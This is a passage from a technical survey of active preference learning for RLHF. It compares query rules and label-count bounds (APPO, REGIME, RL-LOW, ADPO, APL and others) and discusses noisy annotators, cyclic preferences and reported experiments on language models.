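These theorems assume numerical rewards. With pairwise labels, the same calculation gives a shift of about ζ√d/κ, because a small error in a win probability becomes a larger error in the estimated reward difference. The tolerance then falls to about κΔ/√d. APPO's confidence radius includes an extra term taken from DS-OFUL. This term appears large enough to cover an error of about 2Γ, which has the same order. APPO may therefore tolerate slightly non-linear rewards, although Ji and colleagues assume exactly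 linear ones.

### Annotators who make mistakes or disagree

Suppose annotators click on the wrong answer with probability p, regardless of the pair. The first answer then wins with probability p + (1 − 2p)σ(z), so the slope is multiplied by 1 − 2p. If p is known, the learner can use this curve as the link function, and APPO's theorem still applies. The query bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)², which is about 1.6 when p is 10% and 4 when p is 25%.

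If 10% of preference labels are flipped at random and the learner fits the usual logistic curve without accounting for this, its errors are systematic. It will estimate a reward difference of 1 as 0.78 and a difference of 5 as 2.1. No linear reward with the right features can match both estimates, so a correct reward model with the wrong link function behaves like a misspecified reward model.

Deliberate errors are worse. Di and colleagues let an adversary see each pair and its true label, then flip up to C labels in total. Their algorithm gives less weight to labels on very uncertain pairs, where one false label does the most damage. Its regret is Õ(d√T/κ + dC/κ), and they prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to C. If the adversary flips a fixed share of all labels, the bound grows in proportion to T.

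Active querying makes this harder because it concentrates labels on those uncertain pairs and then stops. In the earlier example, the more correct answer won 14 of 23 comparisons. Flipping three of those wins would make the estimated weight on correctness negative, but the pair's width would still be below the threshold of 0.2, so APPO would not request another label on it to correct the mistake.

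Some annotators are also more consistent than others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, which multiplies the reward difference inside the link function. An algorithm can then choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. For a near-tie, one label from an annotator with reliability 2 gives about as much information as four from an annotator with reliability 1. When the answers are very unequal, a less reliable annotator can be more informative because their judgement is less predictable. If the reward difference is 5, a label from an annotator with reliability 0.4 gives about 2.5 times as much information about its size as one from an annotator with reliability 1.

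A reliability parameter does not help if annotators want different things. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer *a* by 2 and 40% prefer answer *b* by 4. On average, *b* is better by 0.4, but *a* wins about 54% of comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens at large reward differences and the minority's stronger preference adds little to *b*'s win rate. More labels would only make the learner more confident that *a* is better.

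### Preferences that form a cycle

Disagreement can also produce cycles, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three groups of equal size give their first, second and third choices rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first group ranks the answers *a*, *b*, *c*; the second *b*, *c*, *a*; and the third *c*, *a*, *b*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each in 52.7% of comparisons.

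No reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the learner queries. If it queries all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If it queries only the first two, the fitted reward is higher for *a* than for *c*, although *c* wins their direct comparisons. In this case, the query rule affects which answer the learner recommends as well as how quickly it gets there.

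In a cycle, the learner also needs another definition of the best answer. Di and colleagues list four that researchers have used. A Condorcet winner beats every other answer, so this example has none. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other answers, and a Borda winner has the highest average chance of winning. Here all three answers tie on both measures. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any opponent. In this example, it chooses each answer a third of the time.

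*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a regret bound of order log T for general preferences, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Its algorithm uses a label in every round. The query bounds for APPO and AURORA do not cover cyclic preferences, since APPO assumes a reward function and AURORA's analysis requires transitive preferences.

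## Label counts when only the final policy matters

A developer who buys all labels before release may care only about the value of the finished policy, which is its average reward over all prompts and its own random choices. A policy's simple regret is the best possible value minus the policy's value, and the policy is ε-optimal if its simple regret is at most ε. A learner with this goal can choose pairs purely for the information in their labels.

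An ε-optimal policy can still lose reward in every round after release. Ji and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks the best action half the time and an action worse by Δ the other half. Its simple regret is Δ/2, and its cumulative regret grows by Δ/2 per round on average. With Δ = 0.1, that is 50,000 over a million rounds. The loss continues even when ε is much smaller than Δ. A policy that picks the worse action one time in ten is 0.01-optimal and still loses 10,000 over the same million rounds.

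On a single prompt with one best action, a policy with simple regret below Δ/2 picks the best action more than half the time, so always playing its most likely action removes the regret. With many prompts, this fix is only partial, because average regret can be small even when the policy is badly wrong on some prompts. For ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, up to 20% of prompts could have regret of Δ/2 or more.

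### The first label counts: d²/ε²

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from labelling. Their algorithm, REGIME, handles tasks with H steps per episode, in which annotators compare whole trajectories (records of the states visited and the actions taken). It has four stages:

1. Learn how actions change the state, without using rewards or labels.
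2. Choose N pairs of policies one after another, each time taking the pair whose expected features have the largest width, given the pairs chosen so far.
3. Run each pair of policies once, then ask annotators to compare the two trajectories.
4. Fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood and return the policy with the highest estimated reward.

Widths depend only on features, so the learner can choose every pair before receiving any labels. Annotators can therefore work in parallel, and a developer can reuse the same trajectories to learn a different reward.

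REGIME finds an ε-optimal policy with Õ(d²H⁵/(κ²ε²)) labels, ignoring factors that depend on the bounds on feature and weight sizes. For single-step tasks, this is APPO's query bound with ε in place of Δ, and it gives about 260,000 labels, ignoring constants, for ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. A more complicated environment requires more exploration in the first stage but no more labels.

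*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) takes an existing algorithm that learns from numerical rewards and supplies it with rewards inferred from comparisons. Its interface, P2R, compares every new trajectory with one fixed trajectory. If all remaining reward functions nearly agree on the difference in reward between the two, P2R returns that difference without a query. Otherwise it requests many judgements of the same pair, converts the win rate into a reward difference and rules out the functions that don't fit. P2R needs Õ(d²/(κ²g²)) labels, where g is the largest reward error that the underlying algorithm tolerates. For tasks with few states and actions, g is of order ε/H.

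P2R needs more demanding comparisons than APPO does. In the ten-feature example with g = 0.1, it would request on the order of 100,000 independent judgements for each of about ten pairs. One annotator can't provide these, and a crowd can do so only if its members share the same preferences. In a task with prompts, the fixed trajectory belongs to one prompt, so an annotator might also have to say whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question. Ji and colleagues object to both the repeated judgements and the comparisons across prompts. Comparisons across prompts also provide unnecessary information, since choosing the best poem doesn't require knowing how poems compare with tax advice.

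Wang and colleagues also prove that a task can be impossible to learn when the judge never makes mistakes. Suppose one policy always reaches an outcome worth x, while another reaches outcomes worth 0 and 1 with equal probability. The learner can find out from an error-free judge that x lies between 0 and 1, but not whether x exceeds 0.5, so it can't tell which policy is better. With a Bradley–Terry judge, the learner can infer the sizes of the differences from the judge's occasional errors. This problem doesn't arise when the learner only has to pick the best answer to each prompt, because a ranking is then enough.

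To get a final policy from a regret bound, one usually selects the policy from a random round, which produces mixtures like the one in Ji and colleagues' example. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead prove a guarantee for the last policy. Their algorithm explores by adding randomness, which is easier to compute than optimism, and selects batches of informative trajectory pairs for annotators to label in parallel.

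### Exponential improvement when there is a gap

The factor 1/ε² in the label count reflects the worst case. If every prompt has one best answer whose reward is clearly higher than the others', a learner that has estimated the rewards accurately enough makes no mistakes, and the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of labels. Chen and Tan prove this in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* for their algorithm RL-LOW, which uses a fixed set of n labelled pairs and requests no new labels.

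RL-LOW estimates one answer's reward lead over another by writing their feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences between labelled pairs. It then applies the same weights to the log-odds of the observed win rates, which estimate reward differences under the Bradley–Terry model. If more than one set of weights works, RL-LOW uses the one with the least noise. Finally, it picks the answer whose estimated lead over every other answer is at least zero.

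For a large enough number of labels n, the expected simple regret is at most exp(−n/(C·h)), where C depends only on the reward range. The hardness h is the largest value of w²/Δ² over all suboptimal answers to all prompts. Δ is how far an answer's reward falls below the best answer's, and w is the width for the pair formed by those two answers, computed from each pair's share of the labels rather than its label count. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same exponential form, so no algorithm can achieve an exponent of higher order than n/h on all problems.

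The earlier prompt with a plain, a correct and a concise answer shows how much the choice of labelled pairs affects h:

| Correct vs plain | Concise vs plain | Correct vs concise | Hardness h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 31 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 86 |
| 36% | 0% | 64% | 12 |

Comparing the best answer directly with its rivals needs about 40% as many labels as comparing both good candidates with the plain answer (first row). The indirect method needs more labels because the learner has to combine two noisy estimates to compare the correct answer with the concise one.

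Reducing simple regret from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about twice as many labels at the exponential rate, and 10,000 times as many at the worst-case rate of 1/√n, which Chen and Tan prove for every n. But h contains the factor 1/Δ², so reaching the exponential regime can take many labels, and the theorem gives no threshold for n. A single rare prompt with a near-tie can determine h, as it can the gap in APPO's bounds. The labelled pairs must also cover every feature difference that matters. Chen and Tan show that otherwise two reward functions can fit the data equally well but rank different answers highest, and adding similar data won't help.

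### Choosing labels from a fixed pool

RL-LOW uses labels that have already been collected. Zhao and Jun study which labels to request when the learner has a fixed pool of prompts, each with two answers, and must predict the better answer in every pair. If the true rewards were known, the ideal plan would distribute the labels to minimise the largest value of w²/z², where z is a pair's reward difference and w is its width, calculated with each label weighted by the slope of the link function. Zhao and Jun call this minimum ρ*. It resembles Chen and Tan's h but involves every pair in the pool.

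Since the learner doesn't know the rewards, it approximates this plan in rounds. After collecting some initial labels, the learner uses each round to compute a plan from its current estimates, request more labels and drop the pairs with a clear winner. The required precision doubles from one round to the next. At the end, the learner requests new labels for all the pairs from these rounds and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels, but it is needed because the error bars that Zhao and Jun use are valid only if earlier results didn't influence the choice of pairs.

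Ignoring logarithms, the number of labels is of order ρ* + d²/κ, where κ is the smallest slope in the pool. If Δ is the smallest reward difference in the pool, ρ* is at most d/(κΔ²), and it can be much smaller when only a few directions contain near-ties. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with error probability δ on every such problem needs at least 8κρ*·log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, with κ now the slope at the largest reward difference. For differences up to 1, 8κ is about 1.6, so the leading term ρ* has the right order. For differences up to 10, 8κ is only 0.00036, which leaves a large gap between the upper and lower bounds.

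The simpler greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of error bar minus estimated lead. Suppose one pair has an estimated lead of 0.8 with an error bar of 0.6, and another has a lead of 0.1 with an error bar of 0.3. A rule based only on the width of the error bar would label the first pair, though its winner is already clear. The greedy rule scores the pairs −0.2 and 0.2, so it labels the second. It combines APPO's width test with ADPO's use of the predicted difference.

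Zhao and Jun analyse the greedy rule on an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a reward difference of ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A width-based rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it keeps labelling all the pairs about equally, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants. They don't prove a general label bound for the greedy rule. Its error bars also come from a theorem that assumes the pairs are chosen in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover the greedy rule, which chooses pairs based on earlier labels.

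One test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and trained a linear reward model on features from Gemma 2, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. Each method requested labels in batches of 50, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods. A width-based method did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated differences started slowly and nearly caught up. The theory relies on asking about close pairs repeatedly, but the dataset has one fixed label per pair, so the test can't show the benefit of doing this.

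In a second test, the reward models chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule scored higher on average than all five alternatives at three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. This test is closer than the first to what a developer wants, since a policy can give good answers without ranking the bad ones. Determining which of two bad answers is worse when their rewards differ by 0.01 takes tens of thousands of labels and doesn't change which answer the policy gives. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should still capture such distinctions, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

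### Learning which model should answer each prompt

In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) aim directly for low simple regret. The actions are K language models, and the policy sends each prompt to one of them. The developer chooses a class of policies beforehand, such as all rules that depend only on the prompt's category, and simple regret is relative to the best policy in that class.

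After a uniform warm-up, the learner estimates the probability p that one model beats another on the current prompt. It then selects each pair with probability proportional to p(1 − p). An evenly matched pair has a weight of 0.25, and a pair with p = 0.9 has 0.09. In the Bradley–Terry model, p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, so the rule favours the labels that are most informative about reward differences.

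Once the budget of T comparisons runs out, the learner converts the estimated win probabilities into rewards, corrects them for estimation errors and picks the best policy in the class. If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, its target is the rewards that give the closest fit under weights the developer has fixed for each pair. The query rule therefore doesn't change this target, although it could in the earlier cyclic example.

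Roy and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on expected simple regret after T labels, both of order √(D/T) up to logarithmic factors. D is the Natarajan dimension of the policy class, the largest number of prompts for which the class contains every combination of choices between two models per prompt. If prompts fall into eight categories and a policy can choose any model for each, D is 8. Reducing the regret to 0.1 takes on the order of 8/0.1² = 800 labels, but the constants make this figure useless for planning. For five models and win probabilities between 10% and 90%, the lower bound has a constant of about 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound has one of about 4 × 10⁷. The rewards need not be linear, but the error in the estimated win probabilities must shrink faster than t^(−1/4) after t comparisons.

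The theorem doesn't show that the sampling rule beats uniform sampling. In the correction step, each pair contributes a variance of p(1 − p) divided by its sampling probability. For two equally important pairs with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, these variances add up to 0.68 under both uniform sampling and Roy and colleagues' rule. Sampling in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p) would reduce the sum to 0.64.

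The rule often did much better than uniform sampling in simulations with up to five models and 1,000 comparisons. Three rules designed for other goals, including Saha's rule of choosing the most informative pair, sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. Roy and colleagues then replayed three sets of real comparisons, measuring how often the learned policy ranked the winner of a comparison above the loser:

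| Data | Models | Labels used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 80 questions in eight categories | 6 | 100 | Near 80% with the adaptive rule, barely above chance with uniform sampling |
| Chatbot Arena, about 33,000 comparisons | Not restricted | Not stated | Adaptive rule clearly ahead |
| LMArena, 3,325 comparisons | 5 | 300 | Both close to chance |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, the adaptive rule reached nearly 80% after 100 labels, while uniform sampling was barely better than chance. The difference is surprisingly large for a rule that gives an even pair less than three times the weight of a 90–10 pair. The adaptive rule was also clearly ahead on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers. On newer data from the same project, with five more evenly matched models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, both methods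 were still close to chance after 300 labels. When every win probability is near 50%, the adaptive rule is almost the same as uniform sampling.

Roy and colleagues point out that their rule ignores how often the learner has already compared a pair of models, and that it never stops sampling models that are clearly poor. Two equally bad models get as many comparisons as the two best, although the final policy would use neither of the bad ones.

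### When the policy must stay close to a reference model

With a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before preference training, the objective becomes the average reward minus b·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where b is the KL strength. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/b). (Ji and colleagues print this formula without dividing the reward by b.)

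Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the correct answer, with reward 0.68, or the concise one, with reward 0.32. With b = 0.1, the best policy writes the correct answer 97% of the time, and with b = 1 only 59% of the time. In both cases the best policy is a random mixture, which counted as a failure in Ji and colleagues' example.

The penalised target is easier to reach because small errors in the estimated rewards change the policy's probabilities only slightly. With penalty weight b, the penalised shortfall of a policy π is exactly b times its KL divergence from the best policy. If every estimated reward difference is within e of the truth, the policy computed from those estimates falls short by at most e²/(8b). Without a penalty, picking the answer with the highest estimated reward can lose as much as e. For b = 0.1 and a target shortfall of ε = 0.01, the learner can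 tolerate an error of 0.089 instead of 0.01. Since the number of labels grows like 1/e², it needs about 1/80 as many labels. The label count grows like 1/(bε) instead of 1/ε², even without a gap, but the advantage disappears once b is below about ε/8.

The same calculation explains how cumulative regret can grow as slowly as log T. After t well-chosen labels, the squared error is of order 1/t, and summing this over T rounds gives about log T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a regret bound of this order but doesn't count queries separately from rounds.

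Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some optimistic algorithms can have regret proportional to T for an exponentially long time, because the comparisons they choose don't reduce the most important uncertainties. Li and Yan's method directs queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its regret is of order T^((s+1)/(s+2)), or T^(2/3) when s = 1, where s is a parameter that balances reward against distribution shift.

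Fewer labels are needed because the target is penalised reward rather than ordinary reward. In the example with b = 1, even the best penalised policy gives the concise answer 41% of the time and loses about 0.15 in ordinary reward per prompt. With b = 0.1, it loses about 0.01. Lowering b reduces this loss but increases the number of labels needed, while collecting more labels at the same b can't reduce it.

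## Tests on language models

Ji and colleagues ran their language-model experiments with a simpler method than APPO. Active direct preference optimisation (ADPO) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO gets a reward from the language model itself:

r(x,y) = b·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

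where π is the current model, π_ref the reference model and b the KL strength. An answer's reward is high if training has made the answer more likely. For each labelled pair, DPO takes a gradient step that raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's.

ADPO goes once through a dataset of ready-made pairs, in batches of 64:

1. Compute the predicted reward difference for each pair.
2. If its size is at most a threshold γ, request a label.
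3. Otherwise, use the model's own guess as the label, so that the answer with the higher predicted reward wins.
4. Take one DPO step on the whole batch, treating guesses and real labels alike.

In the main run, γ was 1.3 and b was 0.1. A predicted difference of 1.3 corresponds to a 79% predicted chance that the favoured answer wins. To reach that difference, training has to multiply the odds of one answer against the other by e¹³, or about 440,000. In a 300-token answer, changing the probability of each token by about 4% is enough. Long answers can therefore pass the threshold more easily than short ones, whatever their quality.

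The model starts out identical to the reference model, so every predicted difference is zero and ADPO at first requests a label for every pair. In the main run, it guessed only 24 of the first 3,200 labels, but 83% of the labels between steps 750 and 950. Nearly half of its requests came in the first fifth of the run.

### A small predicted difference is not a large width

ADPO's test depends on how far apart the model currently rates the two answers, whereas APPO's depends on the width. In the earlier example with weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on concision, two answers are tied if one is better by 0.2 in correctness and worse by 0.8 in concision. After 10,000 labels on this pair, its width is 0.01 and APPO has long stopped asking about it. ADPO would still request a label, because the predicted difference remains close to zero. ADPO's number of labels therefore has no cap like the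 one in APPO's proof.

The opposite mistake, skipping a label that is needed, can do more damage. After 23 labels on correctness alone, the estimated weights were 0.49 for correctness and 0 for concision. A pair that differs by 0.6 in both features then has a predicted difference of 0.29 and a width of 0.63. With both thresholds at 0.2, APPO would request a label, but ADPO would use its predicted label even though it has no data on concision.

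ADPO departs from the proof in other ways too. It doesn't choose which answers to compare, and its reward is not a linear function of fixed features. It also trains on its guesses, whereas APPO leaves its estimate unchanged in unlabelled rounds. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO does not directly apply to ADPO and leave a theory of ADPO to future work, so the experiments do not test the bounds.

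### ADPO's results

The experiments used Zephyr-Beta and Zephyr-Gemma, two open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model and method | Labels | Multiple-choice average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta before training | 0 | 59.79 | 6.39 | 4.59 |
| Zephyr-Beta, DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57 |
| Zephyr-Beta, ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67 |
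| Zephyr-Gemma before training | 0 | 61.13 | 5.59 | 0.13 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 | 3.68 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 | 3.81 |

The multiple-choice average covers ARC and HellaSwag, which test commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. The AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates above its own, adjusted for answer length.

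On Zephyr-Beta, ADPO did better than DPO on the multiple-choice tests and slightly worse on the two tests that use a judge. About three quarters of the multiple-choice gain came from TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 52.25 and DPO 45.15. On the judged tests, which are closer to what preference labels are meant to improve, ADPO achieved 79% of DPO's improvement on MT-Bench and 90% on AlpacaEval, with about a quarter of the labels.

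On Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO's clearest advantage on the judged tests was on MT-Bench. Ji and colleagues also describe a large gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, to 15.85, but their table lists that figure as the win rate without length control. The length-controlled rates differ by only 0.13 points. Length matters because the Zephyr-Gemma models' answers averaged about 9,000 characters after DPO or ADPO, compared with about 1,800 for Zephyr-Beta.

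### How much of the gain comes from choosing queries

ADPO's choice of queries seems to account for very little of its higher multiple-choice score. Ji and colleagues ran a version on Zephyr-Beta that ignores the confident pairs instead of guessing their labels. It averaged 62.90 with 34,000 labels, while DPO averaged 62.80 with 62,000. Adding the guessed labels raised the average by three points.

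The guesses also account for much of the saving in labels. Both versions used a threshold of 1.3, but the one with guesses requested less than half as many labels. This is probably because training on a guess always widens the predicted difference. Similar pairs then pass the threshold sooner, without any new information about them.

Runs with different thresholds point the same way. In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model:

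| Method (LoRA) | Labels | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|
| ADPO, γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 64.26 |
| ADPO, γ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 64.16 |
| ADPO, γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 63.33 |
| ADPO, γ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 62.08 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 61.60 |

The score fell as real labels replaced guessed ones. If well-chosen labels had caused the gain, adding more of them should not have lowered the score. Training the whole model gave averages between 65.6 and 65.9 for thresholds from 1.0 to 1.5, which required 13,000 to 21,000 labels. Ji and colleagues report that about 6,000 labels were enough to match DPO.

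By step 950 of the main run, ADPO had guessed 43,904 labels, of which 76% agreed with the dataset. The model was somewhat overconfident, since ADPO guesses a label only when the model gives that label a probability of at least 79%. About 10,400 of ADPO's training labels, or 17%, contradicted the dataset, yet its multiple-choice scores were higher than DPO's. Some of the dataset labels it contradicted may have been wrong. Strengthening the model's existing preferences may also help on these benchmarks, particularly TruthfulQA, which measures the share of probability the model gives to true answers. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

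The tests also lack a run of DPO on a random subset of the labels. Such a run might do well, because DPO's scores nearly stopped improving after about 15,000 labels on HellaSwag, 20,000 on TruthfulQA and 30,000 on ARC. Another useful control would be to label the first 16,000 pairs in random order and guess the rest. If this matched ADPO, the threshold would be unnecessary.

### Who supplied the labels

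In these experiments, ADPO looked up each label it requested in the existing dataset instead of asking an annotator. The labels for Zephyr-Beta come from UltraFeedback. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), UltraFeedback's makers had language models write several answers to each prompt and another model judge them. The results therefore show that ADPO can do without many of a model's judgements, which may be more consistent than people's.

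Ji and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars, so a difference such as 7.20 against 7.41 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench may be noise. Their label counts cover only the final run and leave out the labels needed to choose γ, which they recommend doing by grid search on a small part of the dataset. An earlier preprint by Ji and colleagues reported a much smaller gain over DPO, 0.35% on the Open LLM benchmark, with about half the labels.

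### APL and AE-DPO

Ji and colleagues compared ADPO with two other active methods. One is active preference learning (APL), from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). APL also uses the predicted reward difference, but it requests labels for the pairs where this difference is largest, the opposite of ADPO's rule. The aim is to find pairs the model confidently gets wrong, because DPO makes large corrections on those.

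DPO weights each correction by the probability that the model gave to the losing answer being preferred. For a predicted difference of 2, this weight is 0.88 if the label contradicts the model and 0.12 if it agrees, while for a predicted tie it is always 0.5. The average weight is therefore larger for confident pairs only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. APL may still benefit because pairs with large predicted differences tend to contain more dissimilar answers, from which the model can learn more.

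Muldrew and colleagues tested APL on two models with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 to label the pairs and judge the results. One model completed film reviews and the other summarised Reddit posts. In each round, the model wrote new pairs of answers to thousands of prompts, APL selected 128 pairs, and training started again from the original model with all labels so far. The table shows average win rates over nine runs, measured against the original model for reviews and against human-written summaries for posts:

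| Task | Labels | Random selection | Largest predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point, so the largest differences are probably real. On summaries, APL did better with 384 labels than random selection did with 512. On reviews, its lead shrank from six points to two as the number of labels grew.

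Papers differ on what APL's selection rule is. *CoAct* (2026) cites Muldrew and colleagues for a baseline that selects the pairs with the lowest certainty, which reverses the original rule. A result reported for "APL" may therefore come from either rule.

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) introduces the other method, AE-DPO. This method is closer to APPO because it estimates uncertainty separately from the predicted difference. It runs the model several times with dropout, which switches off different random units each time, and uses the spread of the results to set an upper and a lower limit on each answer's reward. It then selects the prompts with the largest gap between the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit, since the value of the best answer is most uncertain there. The quality of the dropout estimates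 is doubtful, however. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier findings that dropout approximates a model's uncertainty poorly.

Mehta and colleagues tested a related version, in which the model writes new answers during training, on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the answers. They report gains of over 13% relative to uniform selection, mostly late in training, but say the results are somewhat noisy and that they lacked the resources for many repeated runs.

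In Ji and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-Beta, APL averaged 62.89 on the multiple-choice tests with 30,000 labels, and AE-DPO averaged 63.28 with 28,000. Neither method uses guessed labels, so the fair comparison is with ADPO without them, which averaged 62.90 with 34,000 labels. That version had no advantage over APL, although the two select pairs in opposite ways. On MT-Bench, APL scored 6.80 and AE-DPO 6.64, both well below the 7.41 that DPO scored with all the labels.

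A later method, *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), adapts APPO's width to language models more directly. It replaces the feature difference with the difference between two gradients, which show how each answer's reward would change if the model's weights changed. It requests labels for the pairs whose gradient differences are least like those of pairs it has already selected. A tied pair therefore loses priority once the learner has labels on similar pairs. To keep the matrix manageable, the method compresses each gradient to, for example, 8,192 numbers.

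The supporting theorem bounds the error for very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that its conclusions extend to transformers. In practice they rescale every gradient to the same length, because the rule would otherwise favour short answers. The theorem doesn't cover this step. They report better results than existing selection methods on several models and datasets. ActiveDPO selects a fixed number of pairs per batch, so unlike APPO it has no test for whether it has enough labels.

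### When random selection does as well or better

Selecting the most informative labels is worthwhile only if it beats selecting them at random. The tests by Zhao and Jun and by Roy and colleagues mostly favoured active selection, but they trained a reward model and a prompt router rather than a language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared APL with random selection for language models that write new answers throughout training. The comparison used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, 10,000 examples per setting and three runs of each method. The paper's version of APL first selects the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted differences.

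These are the win rates against the model before preference training when models from the GPT-5 family both labelled the pairs and judged the results:

| Data | Model | Judge | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
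| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection won all six comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, training on the pairs that APL selected brought no improvement over the original model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge, which included weaker judges.

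Most of APL's larger wins came in settings where training sometimes broke the model. In one run with Gemma-2B and the reward model Beaver as the judge, every sampled answer was empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%. To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With Gemma-2B and Beaver, accuracy stayed level under APL but fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.9 across the three runs). But APL didn't reliably prevent such failures. On UltraFeedback, with Llama-3.2-3B and a weak judge, accuracy fell by 9.4 points under APL and rose by 1.1 under random selection.

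APL also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this a major drawback. The objection is strong when a model supplies the labels cheaply, but three minutes on one GPU costs little compared with a batch of human judgements.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have most of the capabilities they need, so almost any sample of their own answers is informative enough. This could explain why Muldrew and colleagues found gains with older and smaller models, but the two studies also used different numbers of labels and different training methods. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which favours large predicted differences, so their result doesn't show that ADPO's opposite rule or a width-based rule would fail. They leave models with 70 billion or more parameters to future work.

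### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues used a much more varied set of answers and found a clear advantage for active selection over random selection. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote answers. An ensemble of small networks estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the selection rule chose one pair for a language model to judge. The team then trained reward models and chat models on the labelled pairs.

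The two new rules are designed to pair answers that differ widely in quality. The first draws two plausible sets of rewards from the ensemble and pairs the best answer under one set with the worst under the other. The second chooses the pair with the largest optimistic gap. On average across four collections of prompts, these rules did better than random selection, the rules used to build existing datasets, and three rules from research on dueling bandits, including Saha's rule of choosing the most uncertain pair. Datasets built with the new rules matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

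Such lopsided comparisons are nearly useless in the theory because it measures only how much the label reveals about rewards. DPO also trains the model to write more like the winner and less like the loser, so a strong contrast can make a pair useful even when the label is easy to predict.

There is less need to request a label that can be predicted. Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule that pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and treats the larger model's answer as better without using a judge. The rule worked well for DPO but not for training reward models. ADPO's guesses may help for the same reason, since they add pairs with large predicted differences without requesting more labels.

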